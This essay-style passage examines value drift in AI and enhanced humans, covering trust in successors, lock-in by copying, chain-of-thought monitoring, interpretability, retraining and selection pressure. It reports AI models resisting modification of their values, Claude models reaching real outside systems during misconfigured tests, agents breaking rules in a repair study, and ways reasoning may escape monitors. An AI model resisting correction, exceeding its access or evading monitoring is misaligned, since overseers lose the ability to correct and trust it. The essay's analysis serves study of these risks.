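An agent that accepts high probability instead of proof may escape the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch a proof about agents that choose in advance a plan for every situation they might meet. Such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves rewriting itself, provided that its rewards depend on what it does rather than how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust a later self.

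Demski and colleagues also consider agents that decide one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose that such an agent must press a red or a green button twice and loses its memory in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $3.50 on average and green only $3. It picks red both times, although two greens would have earned more, so it has reason to rewrite itself into a better planner. To prove that these agents won't rewrite themselves, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such traps never arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". *Seeking Collaborators* mentions another limited result, for agents that can assign probabilities to mathematical claims they haven't yet proved.

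People trust their friends and their own future selves without proof. A capable AI could presumably trust its successors in the same way, but it would have to accept some risk that their values would differ from its own. Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property is unlikely to persist on its own. For example, an AI that wanted its successors to be kind would also have to pass on the reasoning that protects kindness.

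### Goals that no longer fit the world

A mind can also keep its goals unchanged and discover that they no longer refer to anything. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and tries to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. Its new model of the world may not include atoms, so the agent must translate its goal into the new model's terms before pursuing it.

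De Blanc works through a much simpler case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looks for a translation, *φ*, that matches each new place to the old ones, so that each picture of the corridor can predict the other as closely as possible. The value of a new place *s′* is then:

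new utility of *s′* = sum over old places *s* of *φ*(*s* | *s′*) × old utility of *s*

Here *φ*(*s* | *s′*) is the probability that new place *s′* corresponds to old place *s*. In the best of ten runs, the new ends matched the old ends, and the new middle place corresponded about equally to the old second and third places. The last column of the table applies the same translation to a different goal, which is to stand in the second place from the left.

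| Place in the new corridor | Goal: stand at the right-hand end | Goal: stand in the second place from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal survives, but the second becomes blurred. In the old corridor, the second place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, so the agent never had to decide which of these it cared about. In the new corridor, those two descriptions refer to different places.

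De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models of the world. An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its picture of the world changes. But people want an AI to improve the world, and an agent that cared only about its reward signal might manipulate the signal instead.

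Human values could face the same problem. Suppose a mind wants to treat every person equally, and operators then run 100 copies of one teacher. The mind must now decide whether the copies count as one person or a hundred, which it never had to do when it had met only ordinary people. It is hard to say whether either answer would be value drift, because the mind had no earlier opinion to compare it with.

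### Goals that nobody can read off

Unlike human brains, the agents in these proofs store their goals separately, so they can inspect the goals and copy them into a successor. A woman who wanted to protect her love for her brother before an operation couldn't point to the neurons that hold it. People can also barely reprogram their own thinking.

A software copy of her brain could duplicate its whole file exactly, including her love for her brother. But if it edited the file to become cleverer, it would risk changing its values too, just as engineers would. It could ask itself afterwards whether it still loved him, but the edit might have affected the part of it that answers the question.

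Researchers have found patterns of activity in trained networks that influence a model's behaviour, but no list of its goals. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that the same model can show strikingly different values when it answers multiple-choice questions and when it acts as an agent. Such a model might not have one set of goals to protect. But a model can resist change without knowing its goals precisely, as Claude 3 Opus did when it sometimes tried to avoid having its values modified.

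Omohundro predicted that minds able to improve themselves would clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. On this view, even a muddled mind has a reason to write its goals down, but doing so would probably be risky. If the teacher's copy tried to list everything she cared about, it would surely leave something out. A successor built from the list would ignore whatever was missing, and might then protect the incomplete list very well.

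### Keeping values by exact copying

A mind that has a version of its values it wants to keep can store it on a computer, an option no earlier society had. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AI able to do all human mental work would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly. Institutions run by such AIs could pursue those values competently for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

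Human institutions lose their founders' aims partly because the founders die and their successors interpret them differently. AIs don't have to die, and operators can run an exact copy of the original whenever they need one. Damage to the stored data is a manageable problem too. Suppose that each stored bit has a probability *p* of flipping in a year. If the operators keep three copies and correct them every year by majority vote, a bit goes wrong only if at least two copies flip:

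chance of an error = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. A mind that takes 10¹⁵ bits to store would have a billion errors in a year with a single copy, and about 3,000 with three. With nine copies, five copies of the same bit would have to flip at once to cause an error, and the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is about one in 8,000.

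This calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. Accidental errors may, but a war or a shared software fault could damage all nine copies together, and a rebel with access to them could make the same edit in each. Spreading the copies out would protect them better against a war than against a rebel.

The blog Cold Takes made an earlier case for lasting lock-in, using informal notes by the physicist Riedel. Its post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* acknowledges that this account was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Hanson had also criticised it on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied a much fuller argument, but it concerns whether lock-in will become technically feasible, not whether anyone will bring it about. Rival powers with different values would have good reason to prevent it.

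Storing an AI's values perfectly doesn't settle how to apply them to new facts. If an institution's AIs go on learning, their values may drift. If it restarts them from the original file, they may not understand the current world, and a person or AI will have to explain it to them. Whoever does so could then steer the institution without changing the file.

### When the most alien mind is the most stable

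These difficulties affect some minds much more than others. The imaginary AI that wants only a longer list of primes could write its goal in one line, check that a successor had the same line, and store as many copies as it liked. New discoveries in physics wouldn't change which numbers are prime, although the AI might still have to decide what counts as a list. No one knows how much of the teacher's brain is involved in her concern for her pupils, and that concern depends on ideas such as "child" and "harm", whose meanings new technology could unsettle. The AI may therefore keep its values longer than the teacher, even though its values are further from human ones.

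The prime-lister is stable because its goals are simple and explicit, not because it is strange. An alien AI with tangled goals that it couldn't find would be as likely to drift as we are. No human being has simple, explicit goals. Restarting the teacher's copy from one saved state would keep its values as steady as the prime-lister's, but only while the copy learned nothing.

Stability is good only if the values are good. The saved copy could just as easily be a dictator's, and exact copying would preserve his cruelty. Even decent founders could preserve a serious moral mistake. If people in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, many would have made slavery permanent too. A mind whose values can drift might get worse, but it might also abandon such a mistake.

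Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist its designers' attempts to correct an error they made in its goals, because the corrected version would do worse by the agent's current goals.

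## Noticing and reversing a change from outside

Designers can correct such an agent only if they notice the error and can change its goals before the agent stops them. Parents, doctors and governments would face the same task if an enhanced person's values went wrong. Millidge thinks AI developers are much better placed because they know how their system works, can read its thoughts and can choose its surroundings. They can also pause it, return it to an earlier state, edit it precisely and copy it exactly.

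### Knowing the design

Developers know how an AI learns, what data and rewards shaped it, and how it searches through possible plans, if it does. They don't know what every part of the trained network represents. Millidge argues that with people we lack even the general principles, because nobody knows what learning method the brain uses or how it represents rewards. A clinic that worked only through genes would need to predict the personality that many small genetic differences combine to produce, which he considers at least as hard as predicting what a network will learn from its training. Developers can study their problem by training many AIs in slightly different ways. Most people find such experiments on babies abhorrent, and a clinic that ran them would wait about 20 years for the results.

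Developers who know how they made a system may still be unable to explain what it does. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside computer systems during misconfigured security tests. The company searched its models and training data for the source of one worrying habit, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task, but found no single root cause. More alignment training reduced the habit, so developers may be able to lessen a fault without knowing its cause.

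People rely on intuition more than technical methods to understand other people. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, kh argues that voters, politicians and researchers have much better intuitions about millions of human Einsteins than about a large number of AIs. That is probably true of people who gain 30 IQ points, but it is less clear for a gain of 7 standard deviations, because nobody has met such a person.

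### Reading thoughts

Many AI models write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it without disturbing the model, and probably without the model detecting it. Brain scanners recover only crude signals from people, and a person wearing an EEG headset will notice it.

Millidge expects AI to keep this advantage even if it starts to reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers instead of words. Researchers could train simple detectors on the numbers, or feed them to a copy of the model and ask for an explanation. He also argues that the numbers can't be too obscure, since the model uses them to pass information to itself. That argument is weak, because the model may be able to read numbers that no one else can, just as a doctor may be the only person who can read her private shorthand. A copy of the model should be able to read them, though,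 so asking a copy is a better idea, provided that it answers honestly.

Readable reasoning has already become less dependable. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though most of the evidence comes from adversarial tests. In other tests Astra behaved better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

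Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that Astra does some of its reasoning by passing data repeatedly through one block of the network, without writing the steps down. Studies suggest that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives other companies a strong reason to adopt them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. He also expects monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about where other developers might take the method.

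Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity directly. For its assessment, Anthropic used one tool that describes this activity in English paragraphs and another that scores how closely it matches single words. The first can produce false details, so the company treats agreement between the two as better evidence than either alone. In the most serious incident, the tools gave weak evidence that the model sometimes sounded more certain than it was. Nobody has comparable tools for a human brain, but these tools fall well short of the accurate decoding Millidge expects.

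Reasoning can mislead even when it is legible, just as a suspect's diary can. In July, Anthropic reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly stated in their reasoning. By September, it had decided that the models' own account was not enough to support so strong a claim.

The volume of records both helps and hinders a search. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, which staff found while gathering files for outside investigators. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nobody could search an enhanced woman's past thoughts in this way.

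### Controlling surroundings and restoring earlier states

Millidge grants that developers can't easily control everything in the vast body of text used for pre-training. But they increasingly build the later stages of training from synthetic data and artificial tasks, and they can keep an AI in a simulated world for as long as they like. Parents have less control over an enhanced child, who makes her own friends and reads books they would rather she didn't.

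A company that controls everything its AI sees could give it bad values as well as good ones. One advantage of human enhancement, according to kh, is that enhanced children would grow up in many different families, schools and countries, with nobody in charge of them all.

Developers also can't test situations they haven't thought of. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious because none included the relevant combination of circumstances. The company has since added tests for it, but is cautious about how far results from simulations apply to the real world. Missing unforeseen situations is a serious limitation when looking for value drift, because drift often appears when a mind meets something new.

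If something goes wrong, developers can pause an AI and return to a saved version. They can also start several copies from the same point, train each one differently and sometimes merge the results. The nearest equivalent to pausing a person would be freezing her body, and there is no saved copy of her brain to return to.

Anthropic used this ability in its investigation, restarting models from chosen points in the record and changing the evidence they saw to test whether they acted differently. For example, a reminder of the task's limits usually stopped the most worrying model if it came immediately before an action, but often failed if it came a few steps earlier. Psychologists can't return a patient to an earlier moment and change one sentence. Still, an edited record can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and a model restarted halfway through may just continue the misconduct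 already in the record.

Restoring an AI to an earlier version doesn't undo the effects of what it has done since. For example, people still remember the emails it sent them, even though the restored model doesn't.

Millidge also mentions a trap. Developers may keep going back and retraining until the AI passes their tests, and then not know whether they have fixed the fault or only produced a version that fools the detector. Suppose that each attempt truly fixes the fault with probability *f*, that the detector misses a remaining fault with probability *m*, and that a fixed version always passes. Then:

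chance that the first version to pass is still faulty = (1 − *f*)*m* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*)

If half of all attempted repairs work and the detector misses 5% of faults, a repair that passes the check has about a 5% chance of having failed. If only one attempt in ten works, that chance rises to about 31% with the same detector. Retrying until the detector finds no fault is therefore most misleading when the fault is hard to fix.

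### Correcting a known fault

Once researchers have found a harmful concept inside a network, they can try to edit it directly. If they can't find it, they can train the network against the bad behaviour, and they have an exact mathematical description of how each training step changes the network. Doctors might do something similar to a brain through its dopamine system, but Millidge expects this to be much cruder. Brain tissue is so interconnected that changing one thought would probably disturb others. Some patients start gambling compulsively after taking dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease, which supports his view.

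The best recent evidence for his optimism about AI comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then tried again for up to 48 hours. For each test the score was:

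share of gap closed = (result after − result before) / (1 − result before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. That mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, which made it hard to succeed by fixing one narrow symptom.

The best method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always to conversations designed to provoke misconduct. But when agents worked on a single test, the improvement didn't generalise.

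According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of many attempts. In a trial closer to real use, an agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents also need monitoring, since Chen and colleagues caught agents breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though they reported no methods from those attempts.

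All ten faults already had names and tests. A new or very rare fault has no test, so the agents would have no test result to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks. They might not, since after some earlier repairs for emergent misalignment, bad behaviour reappeared in particular contexts. The study makes it much more plausible that developers could quickly reduce a kind of drift they had already learned to measure.

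### People who can't be switched off

Millidge concludes that if people can't align AIs with all these advantages, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. This follows only if both kinds of mind need the same amount of correction. An enhanced human who starts close to human values may need little more than the laws and friendships that restrain everyone else, while an AI that starts far from them may remain dangerous whatever its developers try. Millidge would answer that human drives are a poor starting point and that AIs can learn our better values from text. Much of the disagreement is therefore still about where each kind of mind starts, which better tools for correction can't settle.

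Millidge also argues that executing the 10% of sociopaths he imagines, imprisoning them for life or brainwashing them would quickly lead towards dystopia. By contrast, most people feel little discomfort about shutting down or retraining an AI, though he allows that they may be wrong. The contrast is weaker if an AI's interests matter morally. A software copy of a teacher would be an especially hard case, because her operators could pause, restore and edit her as easily as any program, and she could object for the same reasons the teacher would.

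People who can't be retrained are harder to correct and to corrupt. A government able to return citizens to an approved earlier state could use that power on dissidents as well as murderers. Courts, police and social pressure are much less precise, yet they contain most dangerous people without editing anyone's brain. But they might fail against criminals much cleverer than the police.

### Slowness as protection

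Benson-Tilsen thinks human enhancement has a safeguard that AI lacks, because people can control its pace. Doctors could gradually increase the number of artificial connections in a brain, transplanted neurons or favourable gene variants, and expect fairly gradual effects. With AI, he says, nobody knows what to adjust to produce a genuinely creative thinker without setting off a runaway increase in ability, and a great deal of computing power is already available.

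He adds that people can observe the results of enhancement in living humans. If certain variants turned out to make sociopathy more likely, clinics could select against them. He finds this "icky" and wants the selection to be very cautious and not too strong. Still, people could act on what they saw without understanding every step from gene to personality.

Observing the results takes a long time with embryos. Suppose clinics raise the gain by 10 IQ points at a time and wait 20 years to see how each group turns out. The first children with a 50-point gain would be born 80 years after the first group. If the clinics don't wait, and 10 million enhanced children are born each year, as Millidge imagines, there will be 200 million enhanced people by the time the oldest turns 20. Observation protects people only if clinics wait for the results. Methods that enhance adults would give results sooner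 and could be tested on volunteers.

kh makes a broader argument for slowness. When development is slow compared with human thought, people can put more thought into each step, and a legislature that works at human speed has time to respond. Existing institutions would also fit enhanced people fairly well, as a law against tricking ordinary families out of their property would apply to a cleverer thief too. AI developers could choose to go slower, and Anthropic says it supports coordinated limits on the pace. But they would have to keep to an agreement under competitive pressure, whereas children take years to grow up whatever anyone agrees.

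A commenter on kh's note expects a continuum of ability rather than a separate class of geniuses. Some parents would only reduce the risk of disease, others would raise intelligence slightly, and a few would raise it as much as possible. Much of intelligence also depends on chance and upbringing. People of intermediate ability could then help the rest of society understand the most able people and check what they were doing.

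*HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers, describes the opposite worry. Existing institutions weren't designed for highly enhanced people, so society might be worse at understanding what they were doing, noticing their mistakes and carrying out punishments. It might also fail to give them suitable companions and work, or to convince them that the existing order was worth preserving. Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't believe every item on the list as written, but some give him real pause. Enhanced people's familiar appearance could even make matters worse if it led others to trust intuitions about them that no longer applied.

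Millidge accepts that time would help. Human enhancement is decades away, and after the first enhanced children are born there would be another 10 to 20 years to watch them and prepare. Neuroscience might also provide ways to monitor or edit a brain by then. But he suspects that neuroscience that advanced would also let people copy brains into software or build an AI on the same principles, leaving only a narrow range of futures where genetic enhancement came first.

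### A hundred people or a hundred copies

Exact copying, the last of Millidge's advantages, leaves developers with only one mind to get right, while each enhanced person is a new risk. Suppose that each of 100 enhanced people has an independent 1% chance of dangerous values. The chance that at least one of them is dangerous is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 100 minds each have an independent 1% chance of having dangerous values, the chance that more than half are dangerous is about 6 in 10⁷⁴. If instead one AI has a 1% chance of having dangerous values and its operators run 100 copies of it, there is a 99% chance that no copy is dangerous and a 1% chance that they all are.

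The average number of dangerous minds is one in both cases, so which case is worse depends on how much harm one mind can do alone. If one person could release a plague, the 63% chance of at least one dangerous mind is much worse. The copies are worse for a coup, because if they are bad, all 100 are, and none would object.

Enhanced people are safer against a coup only while their faults are independent. Clinics might all rely on the same mistaken genetic score, which could give many people the same fault. Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that an early generation of enhanced people would form a close community, make the same mistakes and check one another's flaws less.

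Suppose there is a 1% chance that a group shares a flaw that gives each person a 60% chance of dangerous values. Without the flaw, each person's chance is about 0.4%. Each person's overall chance is then about 1% (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.004), but the group's risks are quite different from what they would be if each person had an independent 1% chance.

| Group | At least one dangerous | More than half dangerous |
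|---|---|---|
| 100 people with independent faults | 63% | about 6 in 10⁷⁴ |
| 100 people who may share a flaw | 34% | about 1% |
| 100 copies of one AI | 1% | 1% |

The shared flaw makes it less likely that anyone is dangerous, but a dangerous majority is almost as likely as with copies. Clinics could reduce this risk by using different variants for different children. The reader of kh's note who would trust ten enhanced clones suggests the same for the clones, so that they wouldn't all depart from the original's values in the same way.

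AIs from different developers might not all fail together either. But someone replying to the note objects that one careless project could ruin things for everyone, because an AI is easy to change and copy. If five developers each build one AI with an independent 1% chance of dangerous values, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 4.9%. Identical copies may also behave differently in different jobs, so a fault that appears only in certain contexts could stay hidden in most of them. If operators find it while they still control all 100 copies, they can repair one and replace the rest with copies of it.

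## Drift over many generations, and when it is a loss

Operators can replace faulty copies only while they are still in charge and still want what they wanted when they made the copies. Neither is safe to assume over several centuries. Other people will have taken over, probably alongside new kinds of mind, and both may care about things that nobody cares about now.

Hanson thinks values would drift over many generations even if nobody ever built an AI. He concludes that value drift is no special reason to fear AI, and that people who treat it as one are largely afraid of change.

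### Hanson's argument

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson tells the AI researcher Katja Grace that people have changed their values about gender, family, work, religion and nearly everything else they care about. Foragers who took up farming came to prize obedience and hierarchy. Over the past few centuries, wealth has eased the pressures that led farmers to adopt those values, so people have partly returned to forager values. Hanson describes us as farmers at work, where we take orders, and foragers outside it, when we travel and make art.

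He thinks argument played little part in any of this. Cultures spread when they lasted, grew and attracted imitators, and their values spread with them. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that a large change in values usually comes at the end of a fight between factions. The winners then explain why everyone should be glad they won, and he asks how far anyone can trust their explanation.

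In his post *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson writes that change has sped up, and that social media, genetic engineering and mind-reading devices offer new ways to alter what people want. Our descendants might deceive us, revolt and take our property. Even if they behave well, they will become richer and more capable than their elders and replace them in positions of power. People mostly accept this about their children, so he asks why they should fear it more from AIs.

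Hanson's essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) also claims that AIs will literally be our descendants. He defines "genes" as whatever codes for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour. He says that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Companies want AIs that people can live and work with, so they give them human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a regard for law and liberty. When those AIs help to build better ones, they will usually pass these tendencies on.

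The whole argument runs like this:

1. Human values have changed greatly, and reasoning was only a small part of the cause.
2. They will go on changing, probably faster, with or without AI.
3. AIs will begin with many of our values and hand some of them down.
4. AIs are therefore descendants whose values will drift, as our biological descendants' values will.
5. Anyone who accepts drift in the second group has no special reason to fear it in the first.

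The argument depends heavily on its third step. Hanson defines an AI as our descendant only to the extent that it carries on our ways of behaving. An AI that dropped laughter and friendship after a few rounds of redesign would have lost what made it our descendant. Descent therefore can't show that AIs will keep our values, because it depends on their keeping them.

Hanson also compares AI with space travel. He thinks it would be a mistake to oppose leaving Earth on the grounds that space is bigger and its settlers would one day dominate. While nobody lives in space, all the possible settlers are still descendants of people here. AIs are likewise settlers in the space of possible minds. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. For AI, this exception may cover nearly everyone, since most parents expect their children to have human brains.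 Settlers on Mars would also keep the human brain design, which a trained AI doesn't have.

He adds that natural selection favours an instinct to side with one's descendants, however strange they are. That may be true, but natural selection doesn't favour using contraception, and couples who use it aren't mistaken about what they want.

The same argument includes Hanson's objection, in his review, that the reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares would also condemn our human descendants. He divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", and says that by that reasoning we would have to stop any such "them" from ever existing.

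Some people told Hanson that AI differs because it will change faster. He answered that human culture will change quickly anyway, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter more than how much the changing minds experience. But clock time does matter to people living alongside AIs. If AIs go through a thousand years' worth of change while a woman ages from forty to sixty, she has to live among the results. Others told Hanson that people's desires are less pliable than an AI's. He sees much less difference between them than these critics do, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate culture compared with DNA.

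Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, thinks the rest of the fear is prejudice and ignorance, and describes part of it as "fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance". As evidence, *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* notes that people who side most strongly with humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, much alike and quick to change. Hanson finds this puzzling unless partiality explains it. But an ordinary belief could also explain it, because someone who thinks that training gives developers little control over an AI's aims has a reason to expect most of those things.

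### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's charge that fearing future AIs more than future humans is arbitrary favouritism. By Carlsmith's account, people have this extra fear because they think AIs are more likely to murder people and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson makes the charge because he denies both claims.

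Carlsmith first points out that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him are generally happy to care about an AI that can feel, and don't look down on minds made of silicon. They fear certain differences, and some differences are worth fearing. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours aren't bigots for trying to control him.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for his optimism about AIs. Companies may well train AIs to fit human jobs, but an AI that fits a job needn't have the values of the person who used to do it. Hanson also relies on law and competition to keep the peace, as he thinks they do among people now, but Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind if AIs had most of the hard power.

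A comment under Carlsmith's essay gives Hanson some support. Clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have no common cause. AIs might not form a single side either, and an AI plotting a coup would have to tell others, any of which could expose it. Another reader objects that this argument assumes many AIs with reliably good values. The argument also works badly for copies of a single AI.

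Carlsmith is more interested in the claim that future humans will be very different. He grants it for the sake of argument, and imagines that human values drift until our descendants create a world that is worthless by our standards. For anyone who cares about the future, he writes, "what follows is a need to exert more control". Hanson cites human drift to reassure people about AI, but if human values did drift that far, we would have a second reason for alarm.

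Hanson has answers, some of which Lantz reports. He asks Grace why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we want to choose for ourselves. He thinks the result would have been bad if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. He also doubts that delay would help much, since people learn about most things by doing them. He fears a civilisation so worried about drift that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays, and he would rather have strange descendants spread across a million galaxies.

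The last point is a good argument against permanent control but a weak one against a pause, because a century of extra care uses up one ten-millionth of a billion years. The danger is that a pause becomes a habit, and Hanson sees nuclear power as a technology that people held back in this way.

Carlsmith thinks we can care about the future without freezing today's opinions or brainwashing anybody. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in strict moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that present AI training looks more like reshaping an existing mind than choosing a button, which makes the worry about brainwashing more serious. He also remains uneasy about anyone who sets out to decide what later minds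 will care about.

### How far a lineage can wander

If both humans and AIs drift, the number of generations in a century matters. *Values form a shifting landscape and why you might care*, a LessWrong post, treats every value system as a point in an abstract space, with similar systems close together. Suppose each generation's values land a typical distance *s* from the previous generation's, in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical distance from the founders after *n* generations is only *s* × √*n*.

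A century has four human generations of 25 years, which gives 2*s*. If a new AI generation arrives every six months, a century has 200 of them, which gives about 14*s*.

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *s* for people or for AIs, and one new release may change values much less than one generation of children does. If each AI step were about a seventh the size of a human one, the two lineages would end the century equally far from where they began.

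A lineage may also have something that pulls it back. Suppose that only 90% of the gap from the founders carries over to each new generation, which then adds its own random step. The distance becomes:

distance = *s* × √((1 − 0.9²ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9²))

As *n* grows, 0.9²ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the distance settles near 2.3*s*, however many generations pass.

Unlike random steps, steady pressure in one direction never cancels out. A push of *b* in each generation adds up to *b* × *n* over *n* generations, so doubling the number of generations doubles its effect. The table includes a push of 0.1*s* per generation, a tenth the size of the random steps.

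| | 4 human generations | 200 AI generations |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps only | 2.0*s* | 14.1*s* |
| Random steps with correction | 1.7*s* | 2.3*s* |
| Random steps with a steady push | 2.0*s* | 24.5*s* |
| All three | 1.8*s* | 2.5*s* |

The push would be too small to notice over four generations. Its total effect equals that of the random steps after 100 generations, which is 2,500 years for the humans and 50 for the AIs. The correction also makes a much bigger difference for the AIs. Without it, they end up about seven times as far away as the humans, but with it only a little further.

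The pull has to be towards a fixed point. If each generation only checks its successor against itself, the steps may be smaller, but the distance keeps growing. With every step half as large, it still reaches 7*s* after 200 generations.

For humans, the brain design that everyone shares may be a fixed point that limits how far values drift. AI developers could use a stored early version of an AI in the same way, but this would preserve its faults as well as its virtues. They could also rely on the human writing they train each new release on, but human values drift too. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson expects AI values to drift along with ours while AIs are a minority of the economy, and then to keep drifting with less influence from us. Our influence could weaken even earlier if AIs come to write most of the text that new AIs learn from.

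### When success favours some values

Selection is the most likely source of steady pressure on values. Minds that get copied, hired or obeyed more than others will make up more of the next generation, and their values will become more common.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described two ways this could end badly. In one, minds that only work push out those that also spend time on friendship, music and play. In the other, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until nobody in a busy economy is conscious. He thought people could reliably prevent such outcomes only through a world order with a single decision-maker.

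The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to trained AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection only requires that AIs vary, resemble the AIs they came from, and spread at different rates. Competing companies and armies will adopt whatever works best with the least supervision, and Hendrycks expects this to favour AIs that deceive people and gain power.

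A small growth advantage is enough to change a population's values if it lasts. Suppose 1% of a population of digital minds care only about work and increase in number by 20% each generation, while the rest also care about music and increase by 10%.

odds of a work-only mind after *n* generations = (1 / 99) × (1.2 / 1.1)ⁿ

The work-only minds become a majority in generation 53, although no mind has changed its values. That takes about 1,300 years with 25-year generations and under 27 years with six-month generations.

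Boudry thinks Hendrycks has the wrong sort of evolution in mind. A reader of Hanson's review quotes Boudry's test for domestication, which is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. AIs pass the test easily because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5 didn't come about because GPT-4 beat its rivals in the wild. When a chatbot encourages suicide, its makers quickly try to eliminate the behaviour.

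This is a fair description of the present. But Boudry also points out that breeders made some dogs aggressive on purpose, so whether human control leads to good results depends on what humans select for. A company that keeps whichever version of its AI brings users back may be selecting for flattery. AIs have also begun to help design their successors, which weakens the human control that his test depends on.

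Another objection is that a mind can wait. A mind that loves music could work as hard as its rivals until the competition ends, secure its share of the universe, and then start playing. Selection would then favour patience and have little effect on what minds are waiting to do. But if the competition never ends, the mind works forever, and it's hard to see in what sense it still loves music.

In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson calls the AI that turns everything into paperclips a cartoon, because he can't imagine an environment that would favour it. He may be right that fanatics would be outcompeted. But selection removes any value that hinders spreading, and delight in children's laughter could hinder it as much as a passion for paperclips.

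Selection pressure can also change over time. Which traits succeed depends on what others in the population are like, so among hard workers, honesty or charm may become scarce and valuable. Selection that keeps changing direction acts more like random drift. Hanson has since come to worry that modern human cultures face too little selection, and so drift into habits that could destroy them, such as having few children.

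### Asking the earlier mind

A lineage whose values have changed greatly may have lost something or matured. Under the definition of drift used here, the earlier mind decides which, and the wording of the question matters a good deal.

Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued about this in another conversation that Lantz paraphrases. Hanson listed things that visitors from the ancient world would dislike about ours. We don't worship their gods or honour their family lines, we talk back to our elders, we put romance above duty to the family, and we treat nature as ours to command. Mowshowitz thought that most such visitors would come to accept our world after the first shock. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, for example, would stop once there was nothing to gain by it. Hanson answered that attitudes to marriage, war and death don't feel practical to the people who hold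 them.

We can better judge how values have changed since the ancient Greeks by asking whether the Greeks would be glad of the change once they had thought about it. Carlsmith shows why our being glad that they didn't make us more Greek is a bad test. Nearly any mind is glad to have the values it has, and beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had stopped them. One traditional view holds that the Greeks would be glad, because if someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would see that blocking its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

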